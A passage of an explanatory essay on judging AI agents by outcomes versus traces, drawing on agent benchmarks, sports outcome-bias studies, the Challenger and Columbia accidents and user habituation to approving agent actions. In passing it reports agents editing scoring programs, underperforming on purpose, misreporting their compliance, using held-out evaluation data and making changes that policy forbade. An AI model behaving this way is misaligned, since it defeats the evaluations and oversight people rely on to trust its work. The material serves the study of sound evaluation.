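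But the judge may need other information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the best judge without the source material had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 on a collection of fact-checking tasks, where guessing gives 0.5. The worst judge with the sources scored 0.775. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, showing the largest judge the real fix made no clear difference, and neither did hiding the output of the agent's tools. With the output hidden, the judge had to rely on the agent's account of its work. Relying on that account could be dangerous in the billing system, where an agent might enter $9,000 and report that it entered $90.

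The grades were most useful where the visible results were all alike. Among the 722 runs whose tests ran and failed, 42% of those with higher grades produced a good test, compared with 17% of those with lower grades. Most of these good tests came from two of the seven projects, so the percentages may not hold for other work. Still, the billing team has 2,000 tasks with the same visible result, which is no recorded loss. Grading the traces without showing the grader that result could help the team decide which ones to check first.

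## What a passing test run leaves out

A company choosing between agent architectures will usually rely on test scores, and most of these are computed without anyone reading a trace. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check of the final state. For the billing agent, the check could compare the customer database after each task with a copy that contains the right changes. The agent's score is the share of tasks that end in the right state. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that agent comparisons tend to give each system a single score, which leaves out what happened in the runs.

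Checking only the final state takes little effort and doesn't require agreement on how an agent should work. But a company that picks an agent by its score is assuming the agent will do as well on next month's tasks, and an agent can reach the right final state using methods that will fail on later tasks.

### Lucky passes

A lucky pass is a run that reaches the right final result by a process that would often fail. Suppose two customers are called Maria Lopez, and the billing agent credits the first one it finds without checking the account number. The database will still end up correct about half the time.

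Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, scored both the result and the process on 320 tasks in fields such as finance, law and travel. The task score depends mostly on whether the agent completed the task, and falls to zero if the agent did something unsafe. For the process score, a language model grades every step from 0 to 1 on four qualities, which combine as follows:

step score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking of results)

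The process score is the average over all steps. A run passes only if its task score is at least 0.75 and its process score at least 0.60.

One agent got a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38. It had spent steps 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer. Overall, process scores correlated with task success at r = 0.466, so the two share only about 22% of their variation. Wu and colleagues compared the four qualities with one another over 13,641 trials. The models were weakest at checking results, which was also the most independent of the four.

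A low process score doesn't prove that a pass was lucky, because an agent that wanders but always finds the answer would also score low on efficiency. A training experiment by Wu and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained three models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. Choosing by process score gave higher average task scores for all three models (0.41 against 0.33 for the smallest, and 0.64 against 0.55 for the largest). The task score doesn't include the process grade, so the process grades must have contained information about those runs that the results alone did not. It is less clear how much such grades improve predictions, since they added only modestly in the experiment with test-writing agents.

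### Where the answer came from

An agent can also pass because it came across the answer during the test. The billing agent might open a folder that the testers forgot to empty and find the corrected invoices. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use the term "success provenance" for whether a success depended on information the agent picked up this way. A log showing that the agent opened the folder doesn't settle this, because the agent might have got the amounts right without it.

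Their benchmark, AcquaBench, runs every question under three conditions. In the CLEAN condition the agent has only the permitted information. GOLD adds a source that contains the correct answer. SHAM adds a source that looks the same but contains a wrong answer of the same type. If the agents benefited merely from having another document to read, GOLD and SHAM would raise scores equally. Each model answered 135 questions about Wikipedia articles through four kinds of tool:

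| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The last column combines two effects. For Llama, the correct answer added 18 points and the wrong one took away 8.

The extra answers also distorted the comparison between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points under CLEAN and trailed it by 0.6 under GOLD. The 0.6-point gap is too small to show that the order reversed, but a company looking only at the GOLD scores would see no reason to pay for the larger model.

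Luo and Peng also tried to detect these successes from the logs by searching for a single source that covered both the question and the agent's answer. The method worked well when one source contained the whole answer (AUC 0.93 to 0.97). When they split the answer between two sources, it did worse than guessing (0.38 and 0.14), although the agents still benefited. A search of the billing agent's logs for leaked answers could therefore miss one that the agent had pieced together from separate sources. AcquaBench can't show how common such leaks are, because Luo and Peng planted them. The models they tested are also small and old.

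### Reading the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agent logs and compared what they found with reports from safety organizations. They list these threats to scores that use only the outcome:

| Threat | Examples |
|---|---|
| The score overstates the agent's ability | Agents find answers online, copy a fix from a later version of the code, or change the scoring program |
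| The score understates it | A tool is missing, the grading has a bug, the agent refuses a task, or it fails on purpose |
| The ability doesn't carry over to real work | Project maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions on one coding benchmark |
| The agent does harm that the score leaves out | Agents refund or charge customers more than double the right amount |

Kirgis and colleagues used τ-bench Airline as a case study. In this benchmark, an agent deals with a simulated customer under an airline's written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a required answer that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that agents passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. This implies that agents passed only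 about 1.6% of the faulty tasks all five times. Removing hard tasks raises any score, and the researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed. The correction is credible mainly because they then checked each task by hand.

The logs also showed that customers who pushed for an exception to the policy were about four times as likely to get one from GPT-4 Turbo as from Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two agents had similar scores.

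Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that "a win is a win". Arguably, succeeding by an unexpected shortcut is a sign of ability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate an agent's method. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave later, and one success isn't enough to establish that. The objection does seem right when the company wants only the result. If an agent writes a program that works, it matters little whether the agent was lucky. The billing agent, however, has to repeat its performance hundreds of times a week.

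An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for the log. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports one experiment in which six older models often agreed to an instruction to open files one at a time but followed it in none of the 60 sessions.

### What different evaluators measure

Once an agent is at work, there is usually no correct copy of the database to compare with, so many companies have a language model read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether this gives the same verdicts as a benchmark's own scoring. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled 2,160 customer conversations in the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Four automatic evaluators then judged each one:

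| Evaluator | Information it uses | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | The correct final database and required actions | The agent left the data in the right state |
| Model judge | The conversation and the tool calls | The conversation looks successful |
| Model judge with policy | The same, plus the company's policy | The conversation looks successful to a judge that has the rules |
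| Boundary evaluator | Whether the task called for a change to the data, and whether one occurred | The agent made a change if one was due, and otherwise made none |

Of the 1,007 conversations that failed native scoring, the model judge (GPT-4.1 mini) passed 929, or 92.3%. When the judge read the same conversation twice, it reached the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Rerunning the judge to check its verdicts would not have revealed this disagreement.

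To find out which evaluator was right, two people labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. Native scoring agreed with them on whether the agent had handled the request correctly an estimated 82% of the time, the boundary evaluator 77% and the judge 58%. Nearly all of the judge's errors were passes that should have been failures.

The labelers found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change the policy didn't allow. In one of them, the agent canceled a reservation it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The model judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. Native scoring and the boundary evaluator failed all 11. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations the labelers considered entirely correct.

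The boundary evaluator needs no model, and a billing team could set it up by listing the kinds of request that should lead to a change. But the check is crude and would pass a $9,000 credit issued in place of a $90 one. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the labelers found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of those 29, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

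The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Im was one of the two labelers, and the other worked for the same organization. The two often disagreed about whether an agent had complied with the policy. Native scoring also marked some conversations as failures that the labelers considered correct, which fits the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found in the earlier airline tasks.

### Running the same agent again

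All of these evaluators can judge a run correctly and still give a misleading picture of the agent, because the next run may go differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Lowering the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's output, didn't help, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions. A reported improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

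An agent's scores on individual tasks vary far more between runs than its overall score does. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases in every run, failed one in every run and passed the other 16 in only some runs. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100.

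Two measures describe this inconsistency. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it passes every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimization problems, gives both for three runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. They appear here with figures from two of the studies above:

| Agent | Attempts | Passed at least once | Passed every time |
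|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (*ORAgentBench*) | 3 | 44% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Wu and colleagues) | 3 | 76.4% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Wu and colleagues) | 3 | 71.6% | 51.1% |

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed only about 0.5% of them five times in a row. It actually passed 15.5%, which means it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, so a team can learn a lot by finding out which are which.

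Pass@k is the right measure if someone can recognize a failure and try again. Pass^k matters more for the billing team, since nobody reruns a task whose error went unnoticed. Opus 4.8 scores four or five points higher than Opus 4.7 on pass^k, but Wu and colleagues compared them on only 229 tasks, so the gap could easily be chance.

Scores can also differ more between repeated runs of the same agent design than between the designs a company wants to compare. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of an agent five times each on four scientific tasks, varying the model, time limit, instructions and other settings. About 54% of the variation in scores among serious attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

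Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 AUC, while the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average. If a company had compared two agents on the same model by running each three times, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a tester needs roughly

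runs per design = 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The widest gap between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, which would take about 66 runs of each agent to detect. Comparing pass rates takes larger samples. Telling an agent that passes 70% of tasks from one that passes 75% takes about 1,300 tasks for each, though fewer if both attempt the same tasks and the tester compares them task by task.

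Testing practice is changing slowly. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, requires at least five public trials per task. Five trials reduce the noise from variation between runs, but they don't correct for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks.

### The best of ten designs

Noise causes a further problem when a company tests several designs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the billing company tries ten architectures on 50 tasks each, and all ten truly succeed 70% of the time. The standard error of each score is

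√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. A given architecture has about an 8% chance of scoring 80% or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 56%. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 6.5 is 10, so the winner will score about 80%. On another 50 tasks it will average 70%, like the other nine.

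Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *WingBench* (2026) notes that the inflation grows with the number of candidates and the noise. The best of 100 such architectures would score about 86%.

Real designs do differ, which makes the problem smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value on the test used to choose it:

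overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the factor of 1.54 for ten candidates, and h² is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences. If the ten true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 70%, then σ is about 8.2 points and h² is about 0.37. The winner scores about 83% but truly succeeds about 75% of the time. The company is right to choose it, because it gains about 5 points over a random pick, but planning for 83% would overestimate its success rate by about 8 points.

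Even a single candidate can benefit from luck if the company adopts it only after a good score. Suppose a change to the billing agent lowers its true success rate by 5 points, and the test of the change has a standard error of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and the apparent gain in those cases will average 2.6 points.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports the effect in an automatic search that repeatedly edited an agent's harness, the program that surrounds the model and runs its tools. The search tried two edits per round. Three of the chosen versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 at selection, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. A lucky score also raised the score that the next round's edits had to beat, so a harmless edit looked harmful. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization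 Helps* (2026), a search accepted a single edit, which gained 0.8 points on the tasks used to select it and lost 6.2 on the test tasks.

Picking the top score can also favor agents that break the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs trained on data they were supposed to use only for evaluation, or used other flights in the batch to make each prediction. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the averages, so a company that compared only averages might not have noticed the violations.

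### Testing the winner again

To correct for an inflated score, the company can stop changing the architecture it chose, run it on tasks that played no part in the choice, and use the second score for planning. If the true success rate is 70%, that score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way with 50 new tasks, and about 6 points with 200. If the company has only 500 runs, it may do better to test each of the ten candidates on 30 tasks and save 200 runs for retesting the winner.

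The second score avoids the optimizer's curse only if the company doesn't use it to choose again. If the company retests the top five and keeps the best, the new winner's score is inflated too, though usually by less. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) warns that repeated selection on one fixed set of tasks fits the design to that set. The harness researchers therefore took a new measurement after every edit they accepted.

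Selection does little harm when the test is large compared with the differences it has to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best rule-abiding program from three runs raised the typical AUC by 0.0081. They chose each program using 100,000 flights and scored it on a million others, and the programs ranked almost identically on both sets. They also cite a finding that this kind of bias was small in large machine-learning competitions. A finished program gets nearly the same score every time, so the company can keep the benefit of a lucky run, but it can't do that with the billing agent, which starts a new run for every task.

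Fresh tasks should also resemble the work to come. The flight-delay programs kept only a third of their improvement when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried them on flights from the following year. A fresh test also won't expose a shortcut that works every time. If the billing agent found the corrected invoices in a leftover folder during the first test, and that folder also holds the answers to the new tasks, the agent will pass again. Someone still has to read the traces to see how the agent got its answers.

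## Field studies and case histories of organizations that acted on good results

A company can rerun a test if it doubts the score, but the billing team can't repeat its six weeks of real work to see how else they might have gone. Some economists have worked around this by looking for real decisions that followed an almost purely lucky or unlucky result. Professional sport has thousands of such results, along with a record of what each coach did next.

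### Narrow wins and narrow losses

A basketball team that wins by one point has usually played about as well as one that loses by one. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), Lefgren, Platt and Price used this to test whether NBA coaches judge their strategy by its result. They compared how often coaches changed their starting lineup after different margins of victory or defeat. A coach who judges strategy by how well the team played should make fewer changes as the margin improves, with no sudden drop between a one-point loss and a one-point win.

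*The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the researchers, reports that over more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the lineup after a close loss than after a close win. *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a BYU News release from the researchers' university, gives a wider gap, with changes after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins. Coaches had little reason to treat the two results differently, since teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had nearly identical winning percentages in both the five games before and the five games after.

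Coaches also reacted to their opponents' luck with free throws, which are shots the defending team can do almost nothing about. In February 2010 the Detroit Pistons made 45% of their free throws, their opponents made over 90%, and the Pistons lost by six points. If both teams had made the usual 75%, the Pistons would have won by about four. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the lineup for the next game. The effect is small, but at 25 free throws a game, the higher percentage adds only 2.5 points to the opponents' score, which seldom changes who wins.

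An earlier version of the study, which Lefgren, Platt and Price circulated in 2011 under the same title, examined American football and included a model of the mistake. A coach chooses between two game plans. The right one produces an average margin of h points and the wrong one an average of ℓ, and the margins vary around these averages with a standard deviation of σ. After a game with margin P, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the coach has the right plan by

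exp[(h − ℓ)(2P − h − ℓ) / 2σ²]

A coach with outcome bias updates on the margin, then also multiplies the odds that the plan is right by k after any win and divides them by k after any loss, although the margin already accounts for the result. Suppose the right plan wins by five points on average, the wrong one loses by five, and the standard deviation of the margin (σ) is 12 points. Starting from even odds, an unbiased coach should be 52% sure of having the right plan after winning by one point and 48% sure after losing by one. A biased coach with k = 2 would be 68% sure after the win and 32% sure after the loss. The biased coach is about as confident after a one-point win as an unbiased coach should be after an 11-point win.

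The football data covered 5,661 games over 25 seasons and recorded how often each team passed the ball instead of running with it. Teams stuck to their usual mix of passes and runs more than twice as strongly after a win as after a loss, and close wins and losses also differed in this way. Coaches reacted as much to expected results as to surprising ones. They even revised their offense when the defense had caused the loss, much as a billing team might rewrite its agent's instructions because the billing software went down.

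A coach might also change the lineup after a one-point loss mainly to show the owner that something is happening, since Lefgren and colleagues cite evidence that football teams fire coaches for results outside the coaches' control. In that case the owner has the bias and the coach is responding sensibly to it. The changes still seem to lead to more losses, about one extra per team per season based on the researchers' model of the basketball data.

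*Replication* (2023) confirmed the basketball result and found the same pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and professional football, though in some cases it had weakened over time. The coaches were judging their own decisions, and Baron and Hershey had only suspected that people would show the same bias when doing so. Lefgren and colleagues also describe a 2005 experiment by Ratner and Herbst, in which most students chose the investment with the clearly higher expected return. Of these students, 23% switched to the worse investment for the next round when their choice paid badly, compared with 2% when it paid well.

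The drop between narrow losses and narrow wins doesn't show whether coaches change too much after losing or too little after winning. Platt thinks they do both, and the researchers found that coaches reacted too little to close wins in games they had expected to win easily. That second mistake is closer to the billing team's situation, since a team whose agent barely avoided a loss also has a result that counts as a win.

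### Shots that hit the post

A few centimeters can decide whether a soccer shot that hits the goalpost bounces in or out. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared players whose shots went in off the post with players whose shots bounced out. They describe the data in The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*: 10,679 shots bounced out and 2,387 went in. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimeters of the same spot, and found no visible difference in skill or performance between the players. Those who scored still got much higher ratings from sports journalists, and their coaches gave them more playing time in the next match, though they didn't play any better in it.

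In *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?*, McKinley and Muller looked at American professional players who had taken a shot with at least a 30% chance of going in. The 437 who scored played an average of 67 minutes in the next game, and the 450 who missed played 61. Both groups created and converted chances about equally well in that game. The two groups were less closely matched than those in the goalpost comparison, though. The scorers had also played three minutes more in the first game and had slightly better chances in it, so their coaches may have already preferred them.

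Under Holmström's informativeness principle, a coach has no reason to reward a lucky goal. A coach who saw the shot hit the post learns almost nothing more about the player from whether the ball then went in.

Rewarding early success is easier to defend when the judge has less information. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (*Selecting the Best*, 2026) model an organization that wants to pick the abler of two competitors but can measure performance only coarsely. The best selection process favors whoever does well early, even when chance matters far more than ability, so early luck has lasting effects even though nobody has made a mistake. A company piloting two agent designs, with little more than a crude count of successes to go on, could reasonably give more work to the one that is ahead. That choice would be harder to defend if the company had read the traces and knew that the lead came from one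 lucky pass.

### Near misses that airlines overlooked

Airlines have so few accidents that they have to learn about safety largely from events that did no harm. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied which of these events American airlines learned from. The airlines made safety changes after their own and other airlines' accidents. They learned from near misses only when the signs of serious danger were obvious, as The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports.

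Airlines paid more attention to kinds of events that had already caused accidents, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings, than to kinds that had not yet caused one, such as an airplane rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still (examples from Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016). Madsen recommends looking hardest at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts as normal because they happen so often.

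The airlines' priorities may be reasonable. If airplanes that should have been stationary have rolled thousands of times without an accident, that is decent evidence that rolling is less dangerous than a fire. But if this has happened only 30 times, the chance of an accident each time could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. An airline that sorts near misses by whether their type has ever caused an accident will treat the two situations alike. Madsen says that airlines give near misses more attention than any other industry in the world does, so companies in other industries probably overlook more.

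### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, and its seven crew members died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two booster rockets. The morning was unusually cold, the rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA had known about damaged booster seals since 1981, when engineers saw an eroded O-ring after the second shuttle flight. The design didn't allow for any erosion, but the shuttle had returned safely from that flight, and it did so from every later flight with damaged seals until the accident. According to the commission's report, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time."

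The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, examined this reasoning in an appendix to the report. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times the expected load without any damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to know that it would stop at a third the next time.

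Feynman also reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The 24 flights before the Challenger accident were little help in telling which estimate was right. At the engineers' rate, the shuttle had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so that record was only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

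### The flights left out of the discussion

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and its seals had some of the worst damage. Managers objected that seals had also been damaged on a launch at 75°F. The commission found that those in the discussion had compared the temperatures only of flights with seal damage and left out flights without any. Among the flights with damage, temperature seemed to make no difference.

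The pattern is plain when the undamaged flights are included:

| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because it uses a cutoff the commission chose after seeing the data. But Thiokol and NASA had all of the underlying data before the launch.

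In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used only data from flights before the Challenger accident to estimate the risk of a launch at 31°F. They put the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 13% or more. If the true figure was near 13%, Challenger would probably have reached orbit. The records would then have shown a successful launch in very cold weather, and the engineers would have found it harder to object the next time.

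### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account of the same years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Each time a flight returned with unexpected damage, engineers analyzed it, found a reason to consider the risk acceptable and had the decision approved through the official procedure. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

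On this account, a safety standard can slip without anyone being reckless, because a good result after each small concession seems to confirm the analysis behind that concession. The billing team could let its standard slip in the same way by accepting harmless errors. If it accepts one wrong credit to a closed account this month because no money was lost, three next month will look like a small change from normal rather than three failures of the design.

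Vaughan's account also makes the managers easier to understand. The warnings were mixed because undamaged flights often followed damaged ones, and engineers were dealing with many other problems at the same time.

The same pattern occurred with another part of the shuttle. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth 16 days later, killing its crew of seven. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights.

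The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified six earlier flights on which foam had broken off the same part of the tank. All six shuttles returned safely. If each such event had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle, six in a row would still end safely about one time in twenty, so the safe returns were weak evidence that the risk was low. (The rule of three would give 50% instead of 39%, but it is less accurate for so few trials.) The board drew on Vaughan's work and compared the Columbia and Challenger accidents at length.

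### Histories that begin with a disaster

A skeptic can object that in both cases investigators already knew what had caused the disaster when they searched the records for warnings about the seals or the foam, while the managers had to deal with thousands of possible problems. When Columbia flew, the shuttle had more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had waived its usual requirements for more than 3,000 of them. Almost none of those waivers led to an accident.

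This objection is a good reason to doubt any claim that the disasters were obvious in advance, but it applies less to evidence from before the accidents. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a July 1985 memo that the seal problem could cost lives. Records of earlier flights show that officials were already citing safe returns as evidence of safety, and Feynman's criticism of the safety factor would have been just as valid if Challenger had landed.

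A case history can show that capable people reasoned in a certain way, and readers can judge whether the reasoning was sound without relying on the outcome. It can't show how often such reasoning leads to disaster. That would require counting the organizations that tolerated a similar fault and had no accident, and few people write about those. It also can't show that a better analysis would have prevented the launch, because the managers might have read the full temperature table and launched anyway.

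Unlike the case histories, the sports studies include wins and losses in their natural proportions and can measure the size of the bias. But their stakes are lower, since a wrong lineup can lose a team one game at most. It is a guess, though a reasonable one, that people who overreact to a one-point win would also read too much into a safe landing.

### How users' approval of agents changes

Data on AI agents are beginning to show how thousands of people behave as good results accumulate, before the long-run outcomes are known. Much of the data concerns Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. At the time, it asked the user's permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users ran about 20% of their sessions on full automatic approval,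 while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps instead of 5%, as The Decoder reports.

These users may have become complacent because nothing had gone wrong, as NASA did with its seals. Or they may have learned that the agent is reliable and stopped wasting time reviewing harmless requests. Anthropic's interpretation is closer to the second. It thinks experienced users switch from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

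The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence for that interpretation. A user who approves actions one at a time can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if people were checking less overall. Watching also works poorly for fast, irreversible actions, since a billing agent may have already sent an email by the time someone interrupts it.

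People who lost work to the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would leave a group of long-term users with unusually good experiences. Anthropic notes that some of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to allow the independence they already wanted. Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, so the figures may not apply to agents that do other kinds of work.

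### Reviewers of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 programmers who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything.

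Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, because they expect a reviewer with justified trust to approve more changes but inspect them as thoroughly as before. That expectation seems too strict, since someone with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to spend less time on its work. Fewer comments could also result from better code, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The study did not measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period.

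Other evidence in the study suggests that the reviewers themselves changed. Among those who reviewed several agents' work, approval rates for three of the agents rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. In separate models for each reviewer, approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the calendar date for only 46%. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the similar increases could also have occurred because the agents improved at about the same time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the effect of experience remained after accounting for the size of each code change. It also checked the wording of comments for signs of declining effort, but half the comments had 11 words or fewer, which left little to measure.

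### Complacency or justified trust

We can't tell from approval rates which of the two explanations is right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that many of them click without reading. But if 97% of the requests are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They may be saving their attention for the decisions that matter most, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command.

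A better test is whether people notice an action that is actually dangerous. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its real purpose. At some point in each session, an obviously dangerous command, which never ran, replaced the request on the tester's screen. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

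This is the strongest evidence for complacency. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Boredom could also explain the decline, even if no tester had concluded that the agent was safe. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

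Even so, most of the testers missed a danger that was on the screen, and a long run of harmless requests is a poor excuse. Fifty safe requests in a row are consistent with up to about 6% of requests being dangerous.

For the billing company, the testers' results weaken the case for design B as well as for design A. Assuming the earlier failure rates and reviewers who catch nearly every serious error, the approvals were worth their $10,000 if a failure cost more than about $26,000. If design A is flawed and the reviewers catch only 13.6% of its errors, the approvals are worth it only if a failure costs more than about $184,000. Reviewers who know the company's customers may do much better than that. But if they have approved hundreds of changes without finding a mistake, that record doesn't show whether they would notice one.

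## Which failures reach the incident records

When a reviewer approves a bad change, the approval looks like any other in the company's log. The change becomes a recorded failure only if somebody later notices the damage and writes it down. A team that studies its records therefore sees only the failures that were noticed and recorded, which may differ a lot from the rest. Treating them as typical of all failures is a form of survivorship bias.

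### The planes that came back

In 1943 the mathematician Abraham Wald, working for a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, devised a way to estimate aircraft vulnerability from the damage on planes that returned. In the popular version of the story, officers want to armor the places where returning planes have the most holes, and Wald tells them to armor the places with none, because planes hit there crashed. There is little evidence that this conversation happened, but the reasoning is sound, and Wald's method is based on it.

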